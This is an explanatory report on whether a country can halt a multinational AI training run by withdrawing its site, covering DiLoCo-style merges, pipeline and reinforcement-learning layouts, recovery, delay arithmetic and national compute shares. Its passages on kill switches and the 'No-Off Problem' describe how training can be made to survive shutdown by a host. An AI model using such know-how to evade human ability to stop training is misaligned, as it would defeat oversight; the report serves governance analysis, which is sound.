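# Can one country stop a training run spread across several countries by withdrawing its site?

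## What it means for a country to withdraw from a training run

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Historically a run took place inside one large data centre, but the machines can be in different buildings or even different countries. In autumn 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up that pools computers over the internet, trained a language model called INTELLECT-1 on machines in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run on up to eight data centres, with 30 separate contributors joining and leaving during the run.

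Suppose that in the third week the government of one of the five countries had wanted to withdraw. It could have removed that country's machines from the run by telling the local data centre to switch them off, or by cutting the electricity or the network cable. Whether the machines in the other four countries would then have stopped depends on what the departing machines held that the others lacked.

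A site is all the machines in the run that one country hosts, whether they are in one data centre or several. A country withdraws when it deliberately removes its site from the run. Engineers have studied machine failures far more than government withdrawals, and much of the evidence on withdrawal comes from failures because the software detects little difference between a machine that a government has switched off and one that has failed. Withdrawal differs in that a government can remove all of a country's machines at once and keep them out.

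### What a run consists of

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion of them. Training improves the weights in small steps. In each step, the machines run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and calculate how a small change to each weight would have changed the error. The result is called the gradient. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights, and the next batch begins. A hundred steps took INTELLECT-1's machines about 38 minutes.

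AdamW, the optimizer that Prime Intellect used, stores two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each change to the weight. The weights and these averages together make up the training state. Someone who has only the weights can use the model or train it further, but cannot resume the run exactly where it stopped, because the averages have to build up again. Engineers therefore save the whole training state at intervals, as checkpoints. After a crash, the run can restart from the latest checkpoint, but it has to repeat the steps taken since then.

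INTELLECT-1's training state was too large for one chip. At four bytes per number, its 10 billion weights took up 40 gigabytes and the two averages kept for each weight took up another 80, while each of the Nvidia H100 chips it trained on had 80 gigabytes of memory. Each machine therefore split the state into shards across its eight chips. Every training step needs all the shards, so if one is lost, the others cannot proceed until someone restores it. Each machine as a whole held a replica, a complete copy of the model that trained on its own share of the data. Up to 14 machines, and so up to 14 replicas, trained at the same time.

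Left alone, those replicas would drift into 14 different models. The traditional remedy is to combine their gradients after every step, which calls for very fast links between machines. INTELLECT-1 used a method called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), a form of local-update training, in which each replica trains alone for many steps and the machines merge the results afterwards. For each weight, the merge begins with the average distance that the replicas have moved:

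$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of replicas, θ_old is the value of the weight at the last merge and θ_m is its value in replica *m* now. Take one weight that stood at 0.500, and five replicas, one per country, that have moved it to 0.48, 0.47, 0.49, 0.46 and 0.45. The average movement is 0.030, and plain averaging gives a merged weight of 0.470. If the fifth country's replica never reports, the average over the other four is 0.025 and the merged weight is 0.475. The answer differs slightly, but there is still an answer. (DiLoCo goes a little further than plain averaging: it feeds Δ to a second, "outer" optimizer with a running memory of its own, which then becomes part of the training state.)

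A training run spread across several sites needs a coordinator, meaning both the software and the organisation behind it, to keep track of who is taking part and carry out the merge. In INTELLECT-1, the machines did the averaging among themselves by passing partial results round a ring, while a master store kept the list of members. Google's engineers later chose a more central design. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called the syncer, which carries out the merge and holds the global copy of the weights and the outer optimizer's memory. It exchanges updates with units called learners, each with its own replica, and goes ahead with the merge once a quorum of learners has reported. The team usually set that quorum to one.

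### Why developers and governments care where a run takes place

Developers spread runs over several sites mainly because of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that the largest runs of the time used well above 100 megawatts, enough for some 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to a single site. The other motive is to let contributors who are each too small to train a large model do so together, and countries could combine their national capacity in the same way.

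Some writers on AI governance want to keep the option of shutting down training in case a model turns out to have aims its developers never intended or people start to misuse it. A run spread across several countries seems to give each host that option. A few writers would build it in from the start. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the project's data centres.

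### Ways to withdraw

Cutting the power is the crudest method, and it is usually sudden, though a government can give notice. Opening a breaker at the substation may not be enough, because data centres commonly keep batteries and generators for outages. Once the machines lose power, they lose everything in their working memory. If the government turns the electricity back on, somebody has to give the machines the current training state before they can rejoin the run. When a new machine joined INTELLECT-1 partway through, it copied that state from a machine already in the run, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and the others paused while it did so. The government can therefore undo a power cut only if the remaining participants still have the state and are willing to share it.

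Cutting the network links can be just as abrupt. Jaghouar and colleagues had every machine send a signal to the master store every two seconds, and the software evicted any machine that sent nothing for six. A severed cable therefore looks the same to the coordinator as a dead machine, although the withdrawing country's machines still have power and still hold their replicas. Cutting the links is the easiest method to reverse, at least for the first hours, before the two sides' weights have moved far apart.

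A government can also order the operator's staff to stop. The operator then has advance notice, so its machines can leave the run cleanly. A machine making a planned exit from INTELLECT-1 sent a farewell message, called a "deathrattle", and the others dropped it at once instead of waiting for the six-second timeout. An order can also be reversed, both legally and technically. The clearest draft of such a power is UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward in 2026. It would let ministers take powers to direct the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, rehearse the procedure, and complete a review before starting up again. The High Court could cancel the requirements or award compensation.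 If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking the rules or about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems themselves, and give written notice as soon as practicable afterwards.

Refusing a key or an approval works only if the participants arranged beforehand to require it, for example by encrypting the weights so that nobody can load them without a contribution from each country, or by agreeing that the run may not pass certain points without every host's consent. The participants therefore know when consent will be needed, though a refusal may still surprise them. A refusal may not stop the run immediately, because chips that already hold the decrypted weights can keep training until the software next requires the key. The government can reverse its refusal the next day unless it has destroyed its key and no one kept a spare.

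Ordinary licensing is a weaker form of control. Singapore's parliament passed a bill on 7 October 2026 under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules with the passing of new Bill*. The bill is meant to improve resilience and energy efficiency, and the penalties the newspaper lists are fines. It gives the state ongoing legal power over each large site, but no direct power over the computation inside.

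A country could withdraw irreversibly by destroying its chips. In a variant that Forethought mentions in a footnote, each founding country would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share at any time.

### What can happen to the run

The strongest outcome is a halt, meaning that no site does any further training. It is also the hardest to recognise at first, because a permanent stop looks the same as a temporary one until someone restarts the run.

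A pause is a stop followed by a restart, normally from a checkpoint. For example, INTELLECT-1 lost 4 of its 12 machines at once, training became unstable, and the team chose to resume from a checkpoint. The run still finished, although it had lost a third of its capacity, which is more than each country would hold if five countries had equal shares.

In a slowdown, the remaining sites continue training with fewer chips. They either take longer to reach the same point or stop on the planned date with a less thoroughly trained model. Pauses and slowdowns often occur together, because sites that lose a partner and reload a checkpoint then continue at reduced speed.

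In a split, both sides keep training separately from the same weights and end up with different models. This requires the withdrawing site to have power, a complete replica and someone willing to run it, so a network cut is the method most likely to cause a split. In Google's design, the algorithm published by Douillard and colleagues, a learner trains without waiting for its peers or the syncer, but it gets its count of the whole run's progress only from the syncer. Under the algorithm as published, a learner that lost its connection would keep training and never receive the count that marks the end. A real deployment might behave differently, because the learners also rely on scheduling software that could be on the other side of the cut. A government that wants less AI training in the world gains nothing from a split, which may turn one run into two.

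What happens when a country withdraws depends partly on a choice that engineers made when they designed the training system. Douillard and colleagues describe this choice using three properties adapted from the theory of distributed databases: consistency (every chip works from the same weights), availability (training continues when hardware fails) and partition tolerance (training continues when connections fail). Conventional training puts consistency first, so one missing participant stalls all the others until the operators reconfigure the system. Douillard and colleagues' own design gives up strict consistency to gain the other two properties. They had broken chips and slow links in mind, but a country that cuts its cable also creates a partition, so improvements that protect a run against accidents also protect it against a host country that wants to stop it.

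### Stopping a site and stopping the run

A host country can nearly always stop its own site, because it has police, courts and control of the grid, and the operator's buildings cannot move. But the British debate over Sobel's clause shows that this may not stop the run. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with him on the clause, describes a power over data centres in the UK. By early June 2026 the House of Commons had not considered the clause, and in September the government came out against a kill switch. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC, in remarks that Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces, that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. The spokesperson was talking about access to models generally. The point is weaker for a shared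 run, where the British site might be doing some of the development, but it still holds if the other sites can continue without the British one.

The developer's home government is in a stronger position, because it can give the company an order that covers every site the company controls. According to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the US government made Anthropic turn off its newest Claude models in 2026, and users in Britain lost access without warning. Those models had already been released, but a government could order a company to stop training in the same way.

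A country that merely hosts machines can stop the run only if it holds something the others cannot do without, such as the only copy of a shard, a key, or the coordinator. In INTELLECT-1, every machine held a full replica of the model and could pass the training state to machines that joined later. If one government had switched off the machines on its territory in the third week, the other four countries would have lost some chips but little else, unless those machines included the master store.

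## What the remaining sites need in order to carry on

INTELLECT-1's arrangement is only one way to divide a run between sites, and the division largely determines what a departing country takes with it. In two of the four layouts considered here, each site holds the whole model, but the sites merge their work more often in one than in the other. In the third, each site holds only some parts of a single model. The fourth is used in reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. In this layout, one site can change the weights while others generate the answers.

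### A full replica at every site, merged at every step

In conventional training, the sites combine their gradients after every batch, so none can start the next step until the combined gradient arrives. If one site disappears, the others finish their own calculations and then wait for a combined gradient that never arrives.

With ordinary software, the whole run has to restart when a site withdraws. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain why this is slow at Meta's scale. The standard communication software fixes its list of members when a job starts, so dropping one member means rebuilding every connection. On about 98,000 chips, the recovery took up to 10 minutes. The remaining machines also have to go back to the last checkpoint. Meta saves one every 100 steps, at roughly 20 seconds a step, so a restart could mean repeating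 up to 33 minutes of training.

Meta's engineers avoided most of this delay by letting replicas fail one at a time. They run 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of chips in one data centre, and a control service tracks which replicas are healthy. If a chip does not respond for 60 seconds, the software treats it as lost. A loss during a merge is harder to handle because some chips may have received the combined gradient while others have not. The lead chip in each surviving replica therefore checks whether every chip in that replica has the full result. If so, the replica applies it and moves on. If not, the whole replica discards its gradients and repeats the step without the failed replica. Replicas that end up a step behind copy the current state from one that is ahead. On 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from each failure to 3 minutes.

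A site that comes back can rejoin without stopping the others. While they train on the next batch, it copies the state from the end of the previous step. At the merge, it contributes a gradient of zero, receives the others' combined gradient and applies it, which gives it the same weights as the other sites. Meta's data centres were close together, though, with fast links between them. A run across several countries would probably merge less often.

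### A full replica at every site, merged every few hundred steps

*DiLoCo* (2023) introduced a method for training across very distant machines, which INTELLECT-1 later used. The number of steps between merges, *H*, is typically several hundred. If *H* is 500 and a country withdraws at step 40, the others can train for another 460 steps before its absence affects them.

The merge starts from the average movement Δ described earlier. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, weight each site's movement by *p*, its share of the text that the sites processed since the last merge. The outer optimizer then turns the average into new weights:

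$$\Delta_t = \sum_i p_i\left(\theta_t - \theta_{t,i}\right), \qquad v_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\Delta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = v_{t+1} + \beta\left(v_{t+1} - v_t\right)$$

θ_t is the value of a weight after merge *t*, θ_{t,i} is the value that site *i* has since moved it to, and *v* is the outer optimizer's memory. With the usual setting η = 0.7, the middle equation moves the weight 70% of the way to the sites' average. The last equation moves it further in the direction it has been moving, by β = 0.9 times the latest change in *v*.

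In the earlier example, the weight stood at 0.500 and the five sites moved it by 0.030 on average. If this is the first merge, *v* is also 0.500 beforehand. It then becomes 0.479, and the merged weight is 0.460. If the fifth site is absent, its share *p* is zero and the other four shares still add up to one. The average movement is then 0.025, *v* becomes 0.4825, and the merged weight is 0.467. The program must leave the absent site out of the divisor as well as the sum. If it still divided by five, it would treat the missing site as one that had not moved the weight, and the average would be 0.020.

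Losing a site also changes the size of the step across the whole model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the updates from different replicas are almost at right angles to one another, so much of the movement cancels out when they are averaged. The average of *M* updates of length *R* has a length of about *R*/√*M*. Going from five sites to four makes the average about 12% longer, and going from two to one makes it 41% longer, so the outer optimizer's settings no longer fit. Google's engineers solved this by averaging the lengths and directions of the updates separately, which keeps the merged step about the same length however many sites send updates. Palanciyan and colleagues use a simpler fix for the extreme case. When only one site sends an update, their software sets η to 1, because a setting of 0.7 would discard 30% of that site's work.

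The remaining sites already have nearly everything else they need. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes how each replica keeps its own AdamW averages from one merge to the next, so a departing site takes only its own averages with it. The run also loses the site's work since the last merge. When Palanciyan and colleagues trained a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, 100 steps took about 4 minutes and 1,000 steps took about half an hour.

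Their main run resembled a withdrawal. It joined the supercomputers Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands. Frontier and LUMI trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius carried on alone. Public supercomputers grant time in limited slots, so the designers treated a round with no sites, one site or several as equally normal. The finished model predicted text somewhat worse than one trained at a single site (a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2, where lower is better). A two-site run did worse still, at 37.5, so the departures are not clearly the cause.

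### One model divided between sites

A project can also divide the model itself, for example because no member has enough memory for all of it. The usual method between distant sites is pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds one stage, a group of consecutive layers. A batch of text passes through the stages in order, and the gradients then travel back. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a testbed in which 64 Huawei Ascend chips trained this way across three data centres.

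Without spare copies, the loss of any stage stops the run at once, because no batch can get through the model. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared seven ways of dividing training between eight chips, killing one chip partway through. Six configurations halted, including the pipeline. The two that kept going, an asynchronous server and a ring of chips that average weights with their neighbours, let each worker proceed without waiting for all the others. Eight chips is a tiny system, and Aljbab and Barrak expect only the structural results, such as which arrangements halt, to carry over to larger ones. Sharing out the lost chip's data helps when every chip has a replica, but in a pipeline it does no better than an ordinary restart from a checkpoint, because the missing piece is part of the model.

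Suppose a country holding the middle third of a model's layers withdraws. If another country has a recent checkpoint of the whole model, training pauses while the remaining sites find hardware for the missing layers. If the only checkpoint of those layers is in the country that left, the remaining sites have two-thirds of a model, which cannot generate text. They could train new middle layers from scratch, but they would lose much of the run's progress.

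A run can carry on without a site if machines elsewhere hold copies of the same stages of the model. *Go With The Flow* (2025) describes a system in which several machines can hold the same stage. If one of them does not process a batch in time, the previous machine in the pipeline sends its results to another that holds that stage, and the run loses little more than the time spent waiting. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) calls the difficulty of shutting down such a system the "No-Off Problem". Long, who works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops this kind of training, writes that the model keeps operating as long as enough machines remain online to support it, so stopping it requires all the participants to pull out within a short time.

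A run can survive the loss of any one country only if each part of the model has copies in at least two countries, and the loss of any two only if each part has copies in at least three. For example, three countries could divide a model into parts A, B and C and hold two parts each, with A and B in the first country, B and C in the second, and C and A in the third. If any one country left, the other two would still hold all three parts between them. If two left, the remaining country would lack a part.

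Where the copies are matters more than how many there are. *PHOENIX* (2026), a system that rebuilds a lost machine's shards on a spare one, puts the chance of losing state at no more than about 1 in 80,000 over 100,000 steps. An estimate that low depends on machines failing independently, but a government can remove every copy on its territory at once. In *Agora* (2026), a system for training over the internet, a central program called the Authorizer sends each new machine to a stage that needs more capacity. This keeps the stages balanced, but all the copies of a stage could be in one country unless the program also takes account of borders.

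A withdrawal can also slow the run by more than the country's share of the chips if that country's machines are concentrated in one stage of the pipeline. *Agora* points out that a pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage. Suppose a pipeline has three stages of four identical machines each, and one country hosts three of the machines in the middle stage. That country supplies a quarter of the machines, but if it leaves, the run drops to a quarter of its original speed. The run could get back to three-quarters once the coordinator has moved machines to the middle stage from the other two.

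### Reinforcement learning, with different jobs at different sites

In each round of reinforcement learning, rollout workers generate answers to a set of prompts, a scoring program or a person rates the answers, and trainers use the ratings to update the weights. The trainers then send the new weights to the rollout workers. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that ByteDance uses to send the weights, including to rollout workers in other data centres. Prompts and answers are small. The weights can be several terabytes, but the trainers only have to send them every few minutes to every few tens of minutes.

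If a country that hosts only rollout workers withdraws, the run continues with fewer workers. The server that tracks workers stops receiving signals from the withdrawn ones, removes them from its list and switches any transfer that depended on them to another source. The run loses their unfinished answers and can slow considerably, because generating answers can take more than 90% of the time. If generation takes 90% of the time and the run loses half its workers, each round takes about 1.9 times as long.

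Losing the trainers is much worse, because the rollout workers can keep generating answers but the weights stop changing everywhere. Another site would have to take over the training, and the rollout sites are only partly equipped for it. They have the latest weights but not the optimizer's averages. Their copy of the weights may also be less precise than the trainers', because trainers often convert the weights into a compact format before sending them. The rollout sites may also have chips designed for running models rather than training them, which Ye and colleagues give as one reason to generate answers in a second data centre.

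ByteDance's software protects the newest weights. When the last copy of a needed version is about to disappear, the machine holding it saves a copy in its main memory. If that copy is lost too, the workers wait for the next version, which makes sense only while the trainers still exist. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that covers every role, including the trainers. It detects which role has failed, restarts it and reconnects it to the others. If a country withdrew the site with the trainers, restarting them would require suitable chips in another country and a copy of their state already stored there.

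### The conditions for carrying on

In all four layouts, the remaining sites can continue the same run only if they have a full training state, a working coordinator, data, enough chip memory, and any keys the participants have agreed to require.

The remaining sites need the full training state, either in their chips' memory or in a saved checkpoint. Each site can hold only part of it, as long as no part is missing.

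The remaining sites need a coordinator, which is easy to overlook because it uses so little computing power. In Palanciyan and colleagues' run, one virtual machine handed out the training data and relayed the weights between the three supercomputers. The round trip to it took 3 milliseconds from Snellius in the Netherlands, 70 from LUMI and 347 from Frontier, so it was very probably in or near the Netherlands. Snellius did only about a tenth of the training and Frontier did well over half, yet the run could continue without Frontier. If the virtual machine was in the Netherlands and the Dutch had withdrawn it along with Snellius, the two larger sites would have had no way to merge their weights.

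A run can survive losing its coordinator, because a coordinator is software and somebody can start another copy. How hard it is to replace depends on what the old copy stored. The server in ByteDance's system stores only a record of which machines have which weights, so the workers switch to a backup and the record fills up again as trainers publish new versions. *Agora*'s Authorizer gives each machine a signed credential when it joins, and the machines then check one another's credentials without it. Losing it would keep new machines out but leave the existing ones running. A coordinator that runs the outer optimizer is harder to replace, because the remaining sites also need the optimizer's memory or have to do without it. Google's syncer has one shard for each learner, and if a learner drops out, its shard stays up and gives it a weight of zero so the merge can continue. A country that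 hosted both a learner and its shard would remove both by withdrawing, and the remaining sites would probably have to reconfigure the merge.

Missing data usually makes the model worse without stopping the run. If each site has a fixed share of the text, a withdrawal removes that site's share from the current pass through the data. Palanciyan and colleagues avoided this by giving every site the complete dataset and having the coordinator lease it out in blocks. When a site stopped responding, its lease expired and the coordinator reassigned its blocks. Frontier's first job failed while it held nine blocks, of which five went to LUMI and four to Frontier after it restarted. Over the whole run, 25 of the 2,070 leased blocks were reassigned this way, and the sites neither skipped nor repeated any. Data can still stop a run if only one site has it. In *Go With The Flow*, the first and last stages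 of the pipeline run on the machine that holds the training data, so a country that hosted the only such machine could halt the run by withdrawing it, even if every other stage had spares.

Memory is a problem mainly when the model is divided among the sites. If three sites each hold a third of the state and one leaves, the other two each need room for half. A large site would need only a small share of its chips to hold the state. A trillion-parameter model with 10 terabytes of state would fit on 125 chips with 80 gigabytes each, although training also needs memory for gradients and intermediate results. Even so, Salpekar and colleagues found that memory limited how many replicas they could run, and they moved the optimizer's averages to the computers' ordinary memory to save space on the chips.

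The table sets out how each layout fares.

| Layout, and which site leaves | What the others do at first | Training state | Coordinator | Data | Chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replicas, merged every step | Stop at the next merge, for minutes | Every survivor has it | Needed at every step | Survivors need the lost site's share or go without it | Enough already |
| Full replicas, merged every *H* steps | Train on until the next merge, then wait for a timeout or skip the absent site | Every survivor has it, except perhaps the outer optimizer's memory | Needed at every merge | As above | Enough already |
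| Divided model, no spares | Stop at once | Incomplete unless a survivor has a full checkpoint | Needed to rebuild the pipeline | The site that feeds the first stage must survive | Survivors must make room for the lost part |
| Divided model, spares in other countries | Re-send work after a timeout, then run at the speed of the weakest stage | Complete | Needed to admit and place machines | As above | Enough already, at the cost of holding spares throughout |
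| Reinforcement learning, rollout site leaves | Continue with fewer answers | Trainers have it | Needed to distribute weights | Prompts are small and easy to copy | Enough already |
| Reinforcement learning, trainer site leaves | Stop updating the weights | Weights only, unless a survivor has a checkpoint | As above | Survivors also need the scoring system | A rollout site must make room for gradients and the optimizer's averages |
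| Any of these, with encrypted weights | Continue until the software next needs the key | Unreadable without enough shares of the key | As above | As above | As above |

### Three ways to recover

The simplest recovery is to continue with fewer replicas, which doesn't require moving any weights. When a site stops responding, the software waits for the timeout and then removes it from the list of members. The remaining sites discard any partly finished step, adjust the average to the new number of replicas, take over the lost site's data if they can, and continue training.

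Resharding is for when the remaining sites have the whole state but in the wrong arrangement. *PHOENIX* is designed for single failed machines, but the procedure would be similar if a country withdrew its site. All the machines stop between two training steps, so that none has applied half an update. The software works out which machine should now hold which shard, copies the shards there and rebuilds the connections, and training resumes. The copying takes time, and the new arrangement has to fit in memory.

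The last resort is to restart from a checkpoint. Engineers find the newest complete one outside the country that left, set up a job for the smaller number of chips, load the state, return to the matching position in the data and repeat the steps taken since. This needs more care when the sites train independently, because they reach the same step at different times. If each site saved its state on its own schedule, the saved pieces might not fit together, and in the worst case engineers would have to go back to the start of the run to find a set that did. Google's engineers prevent this by having the syncer save its state and then send a marker with its next messages. Each learner saves its own state when the marker arrives, and the syncer also records any messages that were still in transit. The syncer leaves out failed learners, which later copy the state from a healthy one.

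Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, and its developers store each weight in 2 bytes and each of the two AdamW averages in 4 bytes. The training state then takes up 10 bytes per parameter, or 10 terabytes in all. Copying it over a link of 5 gigabits per second (0.625 gigabytes per second) would take 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Copying the weights alone would take 53 minutes. If the remaining sites already have replicas, they don't need to copy anything.

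The 4.4-hour transfer time matters most when the departing country has the only copy of the training state. Aljbab and Barrak tested "just-in-time" checkpoints, which the software saves only when it receives a warning. These add no overhead while training runs normally, but they don't protect against a crash that comes without warning. A government that orders a shutdown for the same evening gives the operator time to save the state, and perhaps to send it abroad if the order allows that. With an hour's notice, the operator could save the state on site but could not send 10 terabytes abroad over that link. If the government cuts the power without notice, the operator can do neither.

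Copying also limits how easily a country can return. In Google's design, a returning learner copies the state from a peer while the others keep training, but the copy must finish within one full cycle of merges, which was 24 steps in the published experiments. A 4.4-hour copy would require each step to last about 11 minutes. A country that changed its mind would therefore need a much faster link or a different way to rejoin.

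### Cutting the power and cutting the network

After a power cut, only the remaining sites can continue training. After a network cut, the isolated site still has power and its copy of the model, so both it and the remaining sites may be able to continue.

The isolated site's next steps depend first on its software and then on its operators. Meta's replicas report their progress to the control service at the start of each step, so a site that lost contact with the service would presumably stop. In Palanciyan and colleagues' system, the site could finish the blocks of data it had already leased but would get no more. It has the whole dataset on its own disks, though, so its operators could restart training as a separate run. A learner in Google's system would keep training.

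A split between sites is harder to survive when the model is divided among them. Without spare copies of the parts, neither side can train after the cut. If three countries each hold a different two of the model's three parts, the two that can still reach each other have all three and can continue, while the isolated country lacks one and cannot. In reinforcement learning, an isolated trainer can continue alone if it can also generate answers, but an isolated rollout site can only generate answers from old weights.

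If someone repairs the cable quickly, the two sides may be able to rejoin. A Google learner that has lost contact briefly picks up the merged weights again and continues. After a longer gap, it has to replace its own state with a recent one copied from a peer. Palanciyan and colleagues' server rejects any update that a site computed from an old merged model. The shared run therefore gains nothing from the isolated site's training during a long cut, though the site's operators can keep the resulting model for themselves.

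The three properties that Google's engineers apply to training (consistency, availability and partition tolerance) come from the CAP theorem, a result about databases that keep copies in several places. For example, a bank might store an account balance on servers in two countries. If the cable between them breaks and a customer asks one server for cash, the server can refuse, which keeps the two records consistent but makes the service unavailable. Or it can pay out, which keeps the service available but means the records may disagree. Under the theorem, no design can guarantee both consistency and availability while the connection is down. An isolated training site faces a similar choice between stopping and continuing to train while its weights drift away from the other sites' weights.

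Engineers can decide in advance whether the remaining sites can carry on by setting the quorum, the minimum number of sites needed to complete a merge. With five sites and a quorum of three, four sites can keep merging if the fifth is isolated, but the fifth cannot merge alone. If the software also stops any site that misses a merge, a single network cut cannot split the run. But a majority rule gives no single country a veto. A quorum of five would let any host block every merge, but a broken cable that isolated any site would block them too.

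The comparison with databases is inexact. Two bank balances that disagree are an error, but in DiLoCo it is normal for sets of weights to drift a little apart, and the method works by averaging them. The theorem is a strict impossibility result, while inconsistency in training is a matter of degree, which engineers set largely through *H*. Partition tolerance also has a different meaning. In the theorem, a broken connection forces a choice between consistency and availability. In Google's version, partition tolerance is itself a goal, that training continues despite bad connections, so it overlaps with availability. Finally, the bank faces its dilemma only because each side of the break has a complete record. If a country withdraws the only copy of a model's middle layers, the others cannot choose availability, whatever rule they have set for the merge.

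## How long a withdrawal delays a run that carries on

If the remaining sites still hold everything the run needs, a withdrawal only delays the run. The length of the delay depends mainly on the departing site's share of the run's total speed, *s*, and the number of training days left when it leaves, *W*.

### Working out the delay

Suppose a site that supplies a fifth of the speed leaves. The others train at four-fifths of the old speed, so work that used to take a day now takes 1.25 days. In general, the rest of the run takes *W*/(1 − *s*) days instead of *W*, which makes it *sW*/(1 − *s*) days late. The remaining sites may also have to repeat *L* days of work done since the last checkpoint, and they may stand idle for *R* days while engineers reconfigure the run. The whole delay *D* is

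$$D = \frac{sW + L}{1-s} + R$$

If a run is planned to last 100 days and a site withdraws at the end of day 40, *W* is 60. This example leaves out *L* and *R* for now. If the site was one of 16 equal ones, its share was 6.25%, so the rest of the run takes 60/0.9375 = 64 days and the model is 4 days late. Losing a site with a 20% share delays the run by 15 days, and losing one with a 50% share delays it by 60. The delay grows faster than the share because a larger site leaves behind more work and fewer chips to do it.

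*L* and *R* are usually tiny by comparison. Using Meta's figures, a run might have to repeat 33 minutes of training (*L*) and wait 10 minutes to restart (*R*). In the 20% case, that adds about 51 minutes to the 15 days. Copying a 10-terabyte training state over a 5-gigabit-per-second link would add 4.4 hours. *L* matters only if the newest complete checkpoint outside the departing country is old. If it is a week old, repeating that week at four-fifths speed takes 8.75 days, and the total delay rises to nearly 24 days.

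The date of the withdrawal matters as much as the size of the site. The same 20% site would delay the run by 22.5 days if it left on day 10, but by only 2.5 days on day 90. A government therefore loses leverage each day it waits to see what a half-trained model can do before deciding.

The formula assumes that the developers complete all the training they planned, that speed is proportional to the number of chips, and that the remaining sites cannot get more chips. The second assumption is reasonable when every site has a full replica, and it can be checked against an experiment that added chips to a run and later released them. The assumption fails in a pipeline. In the earlier example, a country with a quarter of the machines cut the run to a quarter of its speed, because most of that country's machines were in one stage. With 60 days left, the formula would give a delay of 20 days for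 a 25% share, but the run would be 180 days late if nobody moved machines between stages.

### Several countries leaving together

When several countries leave at once, their shares add up, and the delay grows faster than the number of countries. The table assumes the same 100-day run, with the countries leaving on day 40. The last column shows how much of the planned training the remaining sites would have finished by the original end date.

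| Sites that leave | Share of speed | Days to finish the rest | Delay | Training done by day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of sixteen | 6.25% | 64 | 4 days | 96% |
| One of five | 20% | 75 | 15 days | 88% |
| Two of five | 40% | 100 | 40 days | 76% |
| Half | 50% | 120 | 60 days | 70% |
| Three of five | 60% | 150 | 90 days | 64% |
| Four of five | 80% | 300 | 240 days | 52% |

Two countries that leave together delay the run by 40 days, more than twice the delay one of them could cause alone. If the second waited until day 60, the delay would be 33 days, because the run would have had 20 more days at four-fifths speed. If the software needs a quorum of three sites to complete a merge, the departure of three out of five stops the run instead of slowing it, because nothing can merge until the other two change the setting.

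### How much of the world's capacity each country hosts

The share of a run that a country could hold depends on where the world's AI chips are. The latest estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI, is based on customs records and domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported on 27 October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is still rising, and was 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to the Indian news site ABP Live, which puts India's share of the world total at 1.6%. The European Union's share was less than 5% in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

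Suppose a single run used chips in every country in proportion to these shares. Nobody trains a model this way, but the example shows what each country could withhold.

| Who leaves on day 40 | Share of AI computing capacity | Delay to a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 154 days |
| Every country except the United States | 28% | 23 days |
| China | 10% | 7 days |
| European Union | under 5% | about 3 days at most |
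| India | 1.6% | 1 day |

If every other country in the world withdrew together, the United States could still finish the run 23 days late.

The older figures give similar delays. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. On those shares, an American withdrawal would delay the run by 180 days, a Chinese one by 11 and a European one by 3. The shares come from Epoch AI's list of known computing clusters, which has data to May 2025 and is far from complete. The paper's chart shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to an Nvidia H100) for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 together, while Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

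China's share is the hardest to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound, because China publishes so little about its computing infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two independent methods, which would be 16% of Stanford's total, but it claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The estimate also includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely, and Beijing can't cut the power to those. The highest figure, 21%, comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, quoted in Li (2026), *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. Wu gives the United States 46%, and seems to be counting computing capacity of all kinds, not only AI chips. Even with 21%, China could delay the run by only 16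 days.

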